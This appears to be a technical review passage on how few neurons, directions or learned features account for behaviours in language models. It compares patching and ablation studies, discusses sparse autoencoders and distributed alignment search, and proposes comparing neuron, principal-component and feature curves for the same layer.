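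Each of the 200 units is one neuron at one token. The prompt "The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens including a start marker, and the model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so there are about 2.75 million units to choose from. In a larger set of 500 units for this kind of sentence, neuron 12,056 of layer 19, which responds to plural subjects in English, appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts as three units.

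In the same set, the neurons at the subject noun and the following preposition are mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to singular or plural nouns. At the last word before the verb, most of the high-ranking neurons are in late layers and favour one verb form or the other. The late neurons depend on information from the earlier ones, so a faithfulness curve has to include both groups. A patching curve for one late layer might need far fewer neurons.

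Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking without the changed sentences, using zero as the comparison value, and again found that MLP neurons gave small sets and that RelP did better than integrated gradients. Zero ablation led to the same conclusions, and MLP neurons also gave small sets in two Gemma-2 models. However, all these tests examined one grammatical choice in short template sentences, and the figure of about 200 comes from the RelP curve for Llama.

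A small number of neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons. Keeping about 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of just over 80%.

A faithfulness test can also use another neuron's activation as its metric. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) asked how many earlier neurons and attention outputs a given MLP neuron depends on. They scored each earlier component by how strongly its output points towards the neuron's input weights and by how much its activation varies. In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, keeping a small top-ranked subset and replacing the rest with their averages preserved the neuron's activation well. At moderate sparsity, restricting every layer this way at once left the models' predictions of ordinary text largely unchanged.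 This result doesn't imply that a few neurons carry any particular behaviour, because each neuron has its own subset. If 10,000 neurons each depend on a different 50 earlier ones, the whole earlier layer may still matter.

### State capitals and a single neuron

Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. To trace the neurons behind each answer, they kept those whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits.

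The Dallas question gave 257 neurons. From these, they selected 23 by hand because their automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

- "capital" (6 neurons)
- "state" (6)
- "Dallas" (2)
- "Texas" (2)
- "say a capital" (4)
- "say Austin" (3)

Steering a group of neurons means multiplying their activations by a chosen factor, here between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states.

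They then steered one "say a capital" neuron, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, across the whole dataset, using factors from 0 to 2. For more than half of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is good evidence that one neuron can have a decisive effect, but not that the whole behaviour is located in that neuron. The neuron appears to control whether the model takes the step from a state to its capital, and something else has to supply Texas and Austin. The 23 neurons were selected from those people could interpret, so they don't give a point on a saturation curve. A factor of −4 can also push activations far outside their normal range.

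Arora and colleagues also left 12 neurons out of these circuits because those neurons appeared in every dataset and at many tokens. The model may need such neurons even if they don't distinguish one question from another, as with the steady neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities. Leaving them out makes sense when searching for neurons that represent content, but it makes the count smaller than the number of neurons the model needs.

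### Searching without a chosen behaviour

Agreement and state capitals are behaviours that people picked in advance, perhaps because they seemed likely to have simple mechanisms. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together across ordinary text. Their method has four steps:

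1. On each of ten million prompts, estimate how much every MLP neuron affects the model's most likely next token. The estimate is the size of the activation times its gradient at the final token. Keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Connect pairs of neurons that appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into tightly connected groups, called communities, at six levels of fineness. Remove 17 "always on" neurons and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.
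4. Test each community by ablation on another ten million prompts.

To check the first step, they looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier researchers had linked to addition. The 40 neurons with the highest estimates included between 61% and 93% of these neurons, depending on the type of question.

The tests in step 4 ablate neurons (set them to zero) within a chosen set of layers and measure the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Ablating the community must produce a divergence of at least 0.7, as must ablating everything in those layers except the always-on neurons. Ablating everything except the community and the always-on neurons must produce a divergence of at most 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.7 if the probability of an answer falls from 100% to 50%, and about 0.2 if it falls from 100% to 82%.

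These tests correspond to faithfulness and completeness with a pass threshold, except that they leave the other layers intact. A community that passes therefore accounts only for what certain layers contribute to a prediction.

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, some community passed the tests for at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when the same community had to pass for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass for twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed for at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

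Some of this coverage would occur even with neurons in the wrong groups, because a prompt counts if any one of thousands of communities passes on any of the tested sets of layers. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, preserving each community's size and layers. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, and the real ones covered 9.9%. This is a demanding control because the shuffled groups still contain influential neurons, and the result suggests that the grouping itself accounts for most of the coverage.

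A language model sorted the communities into types of behaviour. The table covers communities at one level of granularity that passed on at least ten held-out prompts. The second column gives each type's share of the prompts that these communities explain.

| Type of behaviour | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
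| Formatting text or code | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar and agreement | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing part of a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Favouring the vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Recalling, copying and calculating | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of the behaviours are small and local, such as completing "each other" or suppressing the word "fraction". Some are calculations. Ablating a community of 42 neurons in four layers changed the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate. The method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

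They also warn that failing to find a community doesn't show that a behaviour is distributed. The data may contain too few examples of it, the gradient estimates may miss its neurons, or the grouping step may split them up. The method examines only the final token, so it misses mechanisms that work across several tokens. At each level of detail, it also assigns a neuron to just one community, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms. The remaining 90% of prompts are therefore unexplained and could include many behaviours that depend on few neurons.

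### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, makes the model prefer words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Keeping only those six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in those six layers, gave a median of 0.053.

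Three of those four always-on neurons are also among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed by hand, so the two studies seem to have found the same constantly active neurons. "Six neurons" here means six in addition to the four always-on ones.

Ablating the other neurons in the six layers as well, again except for the always-on ones, reduced the median damage from 4.99 to 3.15. Similarly, ablating all of GPT-2 Small's attention heads did less harm than ablating 26 of them. The other neurons may make the model more likely to predict the wrong words once the six are ablated.

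To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts for which the community had passed. They ablated everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons. These are the mean divergences for some of the subsets:

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
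| Those in layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The one in layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 alone achieves 86% of the total reduction in divergence, and adding the one in layer 5 achieves almost all of it. A curve that adds neurons in this order saturates at *k* = 2. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including the one in layer 14, makes almost no difference, so single ablations within the group would give no useful basis for ranking the neurons.

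Shilov and colleagues interpret this as redundant voting, in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. These contributions could add up in the logits without interacting. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and six neurons each add 2 to the logit difference, raising it from −5 to 7. Removing one to six of them gives divergences of 0.004, 0.04, 0.31, 1.3, 3.0 and 5.0 respectively. The first removals have little effect because the right word still has a large lead. The measured pattern is similar, so it could arise without neurons becoming more active when others are removed. Measuring in logits the effect of removing each subset would help to distinguish these explanations.

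Other communities are more sensitive to losing a neuron. In a community of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### An earlier result from GPT-2 XL

In 2023, the evidence seemed to favour much larger groups of neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. If a group of neurons represents years, for example, copying its values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers measured how often this copying, called patching, produced the expected answer on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capitals.

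For each task, Huang and colleagues patched from 1% to 100% of the neurons. They chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, or by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words. Choosing by description did about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. Choosing by activation did much better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. They describe this as hundreds of neurons, though 20% of a 6,400-neuron layer is 1,280. They found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

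The ranking behind the 20% figure measures each neuron's correlation with the input, not its effect on the output, so 20% is an upper limit on how many neurons the task required. The newer studies rank neurons by their estimated effects on the output, which is one reason they find smaller groups. They also choose neurons from many layers, whereas the neurons in the 20% all had to come from one layer.

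Some single neurons clearly have large effects, such as the "say a capital" neuron and the one in the copying group. These examples don't simply overturn the earlier result, because the tests differ. Scaling or removing a neuron can show that it controls a step, while Huang and colleagues required the patched value to produce a particular answer. Yavuz's two-fact questions are closer to that requirement, and a single neuron was sometimes enough to flip the answer to them.

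### Patching the input to a classifier

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) reports a top-k curve that looks like an ordinary patching curve but measures something different. BERT is an older language model that turns text into vectors. Blicharz and Grunwald took the vector for a special summary token at each of BERT's 12 layers, giving 12 × 768 = 9,216 coordinates that they call neurons. They then trained a linear classifier on these coordinates to distinguish human writing from text by six AI generators.

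A second classifier, trained to use as few coordinates as possible, selected an average of 58 to 85 neurons for each generator. Blicharz and Grunwald ranked these neurons by the size of their weights in this classifier. They copied the top *k* values from an AI text into the stored values for a randomly paired human text of the same type, such as a news article or a review, and measured how often the first classifier's output changed from human to AI. The table gives these percentages for three generators.

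| Generator | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 50 | All selected | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
| Cohere | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 2.02 | 5.43 | 8.15 | 0.79 |

The selected neurons changed 10 to 16 times as many verdicts as random ones, so the selection matters. Blicharz and Grunwald call them sufficient to drive the classifier's AI verdicts, which is a strong claim for patches that changed at most 8% of verdicts. Patching all 9,216 coordinates would give the classifier exactly the AI text's vector. Since the classifier is 90.5% to 98.8% accurate, the full curve would end with roughly 80% to 98% of verdicts changed. The selected sets therefore reach only about 1% to 10% of the curve's final height.

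A new classifier trained on only the most consistently selected neurons was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time. These neurons therefore contain a great deal of information about authorship, but the original classifier may not rely mainly on them.

Replacing the selected neurons' values with their average across texts lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the information is spread redundantly over many neurons. The effect is also weak partly because, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the average lies halfway between the two groups. Averaging therefore changes the neurons' values only half as much, on average, as copying in values from the other group.

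These patches don't rerun BERT's later layers, so changing a coordinate from layer 3 leaves the stored values from layers 4 to 12 as they were. The experiment is therefore evidence about the classifier, not about how BERT processes text. Since the classifier is linear, the neurons' effects on its score add exactly, and any interaction in the curve must come from the threshold between the two verdicts.

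### Why the values of *k* don't form one scale

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects *k*:

| Study | Model | Behaviour | Unit | Ranking | Intervention | *k* reached | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | Singular or plural verb | MLP neuron at one token | RelP | Keep the top *k* and average the rest, and the reverse | About 200 across all layers | Held-out sentences, other rankings and units |
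| Arora and colleagues, capitals | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Capital of a city's state | MLP neuron at one token | RelP, then selection by hand | Scale activations | 257 traced, 23 selected, 1 steered on all questions | Whether effects match the labels |
| Shilov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Next token in ordinary text | MLP neuron at the final token | Activation times gradient, then grouping | Zero the group, or the other neurons in its layers | Up to 128, and 6 for "an" | Shuffled groups, random neurons |
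| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Numbers, tenses, capitals | MLP neuron | Correlation with the relevant words | Patch from another prompt | 20% of the first layer for 80% of the effect | Random-k |
| Blicharz and Grunwald | BERT with a linear classifier | Detecting AI text | Coordinate of a summary vector | Weights of a sparse classifier | Patch stored activations | 53 to 92 of 9,216 | Random-k |

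A single mechanism can give several values of *k*. Suppose one early neuron is active at three tokens and feeds one late neuron at the final token, and the late neuron determines the answer. Patching the late neuron gives *k* = 1. A faithfulness test gives *k* = 2 if it counts neurons and *k* = 4 if it counts each neuron at each token. If the layers also contain three always-on neurons, the count rises unless the researcher leaves them out.

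The value of *k* also depends on what counts as success. Two hundred units restored nearly all of the MLP layers' contribution to agreement, while 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL gave 80% of one layer's effect and about 70 coordinates changed a few per cent of the BERT classifier's verdicts. Ranking these counts by size would be misleading because the effects are so different. Expressing them as percentages doesn't make them comparable, because the totals range from 6,400 neurons in one layer to millions of neuron-token combinations.

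A model's behaviour can depend on a small group of neurons spread across many layers even when the curve for each layer is nearly flat. Removing the layer 14 neuron from the "an" group made almost no difference while the other five remained. If the same holds in the intact model, ablating more and more neurons in layer 14 alone might never have a large effect, even though the six neurons, each in a different layer, are together essential. To learn how the effect is spread within layer 14, a researcher would have to rank and intervene on that layer's neurons separately, and report the state of the other layers during the intervention.

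## Neurons, directions and learned features

Every curve so far has used neurons as the units to patch. A layer's activity can also be divided in other ways, and the choice of unit can change the curve from a straight line to one that saturates immediately.

### One direction across 512 neurons

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, all of them 0 in the target run and 1 in the source run, and later layers respond only to their average. Patching one neuron raises the average by 1/512, so the neuron curve is a straight line. The top 51 neurons give 10% of the whole-layer effect, and reaching 80% takes 410. On the usual reading of such a curve, the effect is as distributed as it could be.

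Yet the mechanism uses only one number, the layer's position along the direction that gives every neuron equal weight. Let *v* be a direction of length 1, and let Δ be the source activations minus the target activations. Patching along *v* changes only that position:

new activations = target activations + (Δ·*v*) *v*.

In the example, every entry of *v* is 1/√512, and patching *v* alone produces the whole effect. A curve that starts with *v* saturates at *k* = 1.

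Conversely, an effect carried by one neuron can look evenly spread when measured along other directions. Suppose that a single neuron in a layer of 512 carries the whole effect and later layers respond linearly. We can choose 512 perpendicular directions that each have a weight of 1/√512 or −1/√512 on every neuron. Patching along any one of them gives 1/512 of the effect, so the curve for these directions is a straight line.

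For small changes, the effect of patching along *v* is (*g*·*v*)(Δ·*v*), where *g* is the gradient of the metric. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for any complete set of perpendicular axes, these effects add up to the whole-layer effect, *g*·Δ. Changing the axes therefore changes how the total is divided among them but not the endpoint of the additive prediction.

If *g* and Δ point the same way, the best 51 of 512 random axes give about 44% of the effect, and the best 162 give about 80%. This is a useful baseline because a neuron curve of the same shape could come from a single direction unrelated to individual neurons.

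For a single pair of inputs, some direction always carries the whole effect, because patching along Δ turns the target activations into the source activations. The claim that one direction carries a behaviour is therefore informative only if the same direction works for many pairs.

### When neuron axes are special

Neuron axes are special only if some computation treats each neuron separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard argument. If one linear step produces a vector and another takes it as input, we can rotate the vector after the first step and undo the rotation in the second without changing the output. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer the original axes.

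An element-wise nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, breaks this symmetry. For example, replacing negative values with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45° to (1.41, 0), the nonlinearity changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Researchers call axes that the architecture favours in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful but doesn't guarantee that they are.

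A transformer's MLP activations come directly after an element-wise nonlinearity, but the MLP's output and the residual stream don't. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but not in the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares independently trained language models with up to 70 million parameters and finds that their residual-stream axes differ by what looks like a random rotation.

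Training may still make some residual-stream axes special. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a privileged basis emerges there in practice, and researchers attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) suggests that an axis may also become special by getting most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so responding to what they respond to.

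This affects what can be concluded from some of the earlier curves. The "neurons" in the gender-bias experiments of Vig and colleagues and in the BERT experiment are not MLP activations, and the architecture gives little reason to expect an effect to line up with single coordinates. A gradual curve in either case is therefore weak evidence of a complicated mechanism. The 512 recurrent units of the brain-to-speech decoder are more plausible as natural axes, because recurrent networks normally compute their hidden units with element-wise functions, although the linear layer after them would work equally well with rotated axes.

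### Activations and outputs of the same MLP

Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of axes on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used integrated gradients to rank the coordinates of the MLP activations, just before the down-projection, and of the MLP outputs, just after it. They measured how many coordinates of each kind they had to keep to preserve the behaviour, and needed about 100 times fewer activation coordinates than output coordinates.

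The MLP's outputs are a linear function of its neuron activations, so they contain no extra information about the sentence. But the down-projection spreads each neuron's contribution over as many as 4,096 output coordinates, and preserving that contribution may require keeping most of them. A researcher who looked only at the outputs could conclude that agreement depends on activity across the whole MLP, when a small set of neurons before the down-projection accounts for it.

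Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. The number of units may also contribute, since each layer has 14,336 activations but only 4,096 outputs, so a ranking of activations has more to choose from. Randomly rotating the activations before ranking them would separate the two explanations, because it removes the privileged basis but keeps the number of coordinates the same.

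### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have often assumed that neurons are poor units and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better ones. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers:

*f* = nonlinearity(*W* (*x* − *b*) + *c*),

where *W*, *b* and *c* are learned. Each number *f*ᵢ belongs to a feature, which also has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ in activation space. The decoder adds these directions up to rebuild the vector:

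*x* = constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + error.

Training keeps the error small while leaving most features at zero on each input. There are more features than neurons, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

Arora and colleagues tested SAEs with eight times as many features as the vectors have coordinates. With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than circuits of MLP neurons. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons did as well as the learned features. They suggest that newer MLP designs may favour sparse activations, so neurons may compare less well with SAE features in older models.

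Their main objection to SAEs is the error term. An SAE reconstructs the layer's activations imperfectly, and the part it misses stays in a vector that nobody has interpreted. The SAE circuits in their comparison could include this error term as a unit if its score was high enough, which makes *k* hard to interpret. An SAE that always returned zero would leave the entire layer in the error term, and if that counted as one unit, the curve would saturate at *k* = 1.

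*k* also depends on the size of the dictionary (the full set of features). A larger dictionary may split a feature for "plural noun" into separate features for people, animals and objects, which would raise *k* even though the model hadn't changed.

### Directions that a search creates

SAE training doesn't take the language model's output into account, but distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its directions to produce the desired output. DAS may therefore find a direction that can steer the model but that the model doesn't normally use.

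Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

Neuron 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but its value is always 0. Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output. If we patch a target run with *x* = 1 from a source run with *x* = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the target's activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source run. The patch has used the difference in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2, and has left neuron 3 unchanged. A neuron curve for this network would correctly rank neuron 3 first.

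In a real MLP, the down-projection ignores many directions. In GPT-2 Small it reduces 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the order of the two names in the name-completion task. They patched between prompts in which the names had swapped places, at the last token of layer 8:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
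|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average. Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the down-projection ignores. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and they consider it a faithful representation of name order.

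They also describe the possibility that the MLP contains two directions that both represent name order and normally cancel. Patching one of them would then reveal a real signal. They think this is unlikely because it would require such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about distributed representations, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects directions the network uses. In the three-neuron network, they remove the disconnected part of neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

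The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, so the test favours the wrong direction. This result depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both directions keep 100% of their effect. The test fails to single out neuron 3 in either case. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because a rotation of the hidden layer can make the illusory direction the faithful one.

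The reply is also right that a large disconnected part proves little. In GPT-2 Small's MLP, even the average single-neuron direction has at least three quarters of its squared length in dimensions that the down-projection maps to zero. The stronger evidence in the GPT-2 experiment is that patching the whole MLP didn't weaken the right answer at all.

Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% rate of changed answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Since some direction always works for a single pair, success shows little unless the direction also works for other facts.

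The dispute leaves open whether a dormant direction counts as part of the mechanism. A saturation curve should measure what the model does on natural inputs, and neuron 2 is never active on those. Grant and colleagues point out that variation along a dormant direction departs from natural activations by definition, so a check for unnatural mixtures should detect it.

### Effects larger than the whole layer

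Tanyel and Ayvaz ask how a learned direction can have a larger effect than the vector that contains it. The effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can exceed the whole only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number. For example, if the source and target activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is *g* = (1, 1), patching the whole vector has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *g* has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207.

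This halfway direction gives the largest possible effect. If θ is the angle between Δ and *g*, its effect relative to the whole is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° between Δ and *g* at the last internal vector before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, a single direction can have up to 3.3 times the effect of the whole vector. In the 512-neuron example, Δ and *g* are parallel, so no direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector.

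Random axes can also overshoot the whole-layer effect without any search for a strong direction. At an angle of 79.7°, a curve over 512 random axes, sorted by effect, would peak at about *k* = 285 with 2.3 times the whole-layer effect, then fall. A peak may therefore come from the axes, even when the response is linear.

The training objective determines whether DAS reaches such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 90 tasks on fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching the whole last internal vector reproduces the source run's output exactly. They first trained DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a higher probability of the source answer. In the 1,124 cases where they had found some direction that could exceed the full patch's effect, DAS exceeded it in 1,096. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the full patch, depending on the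 model. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error that targets the full patch's effect, DAS differed from that effect by a median of 3.0%.

Testing on held-out inputs corrects for selection on noise but doesn't solve this problem. On the test prompts of RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, DAS exceeded the whole effect in 223 of the 224 cases where it could. The excess comes from a direction that works equally well on new inputs.

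Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared DAS with whole-vector patching in six smaller models, at 18,221 locations that each correspond to one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

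They recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place. If the learned effect is larger, the excess isn't additional evidence about that place. If patching the whole vector has no effect, the learned effect doesn't show that the model uses that vector. The comparison measures only effect size, so it can't determine which directions are faithful. In the three-neuron network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole layer, while patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole vector at that direction's location.

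### Topographic training

Training can also change how concentrated an effect is in a fixed set of units. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image classifiers with an extra penalty. They arranged the outputs of each attention layer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units:

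penalty = α × sum over neighbours of ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖².

A larger α pushes neighbouring units to respond to similar things. These outputs come from a linear step, so the architecture doesn't favour their axes, but a penalty that compares particular units can favour them.

For each of 20 image classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units the class activated most. They copied these units' values from an image of that class into an image of another, measured the size of the change in the class's logit, and divided it by the change from patching 16 random units. Monosemanticity measures how selectively a unit responds to one class, from 0 to 1.

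| Penalty strength α | Effect relative to random units | Mean monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 |

The selected units had more influence relative to random ones, but single units became no easier to interpret. Two networks that perform the same task may therefore have different curves because their training differed, and the network with the steeper curve needn't have more meaningful neurons.

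The evidence is limited. Each setting had only three training runs, and a test that treats each run as one observation gives *p* = 0.082. The much lower *p* < 0.0001 comes from counting 20 classes in each of three runs as 60 observations. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by activity rather than position, and with the strongest penalty these units were only 6.1% closer together on the grid than without it. The metric ignores the sign of the logit change, so a higher ratio shows more influence but not necessarily a better ability to produce the right class. A full saturation curve would show whether the networks differ most at 16 units.

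### Three curves for one layer

A researcher can draw curves for the same layer in neuron, principal-component and learned-feature coordinates to find out whether a gradual neuron curve reflects a complicated mechanism or unsuitable axes. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the activations vary most. Like SAE training, it doesn't use the effect on the output, so it doesn't actively search for inflated directions.

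All three curves should use the same inputs, metric and direction of patching. The researcher fits the components and the SAE on separate data and uses held-out rankings, as for a neuron curve. Once the SAE's error term is included, all three curves end at the same whole-layer effect. Adding that term as a separate final step shows how much of the effect the features don't capture. A fourth curve, averaged over several random rotations of the layer, gives the baseline for arbitrary axes.

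| Mechanism | Neurons | Principal components | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Saturates at *k* = 1 | Early if a component lines up with the neuron | Early if a feature matches the neuron |
| One direction with equal weight on all neurons | Straight line | Early if the direction stands out in variance | Early if a feature matches the direction |
| Many directions with similar, independent effects | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual |

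An early rise in any of the three curves is evidence of a simple mechanism, provided that the curve is clearly above those for random rotations and its early points don't greatly exceed the whole-layer effect. Gradual rises in all three are weaker evidence of a distributed mechanism, because a simple one could be missed if the principal components have nearly equal variance, which makes their axes arbitrary, and the SAE lacks the relevant feature.

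The recurrent layer of the brain-to-speech decoder would be a practical place to start. It has 512 neurons and 512 principal components, so ranking either set would take the same number of passes. If the top five components improved the score as much as the top thirty neurons, the compact subset that Maghsoudi and colleagues describe might be just the most visible part of a pattern across the layer.
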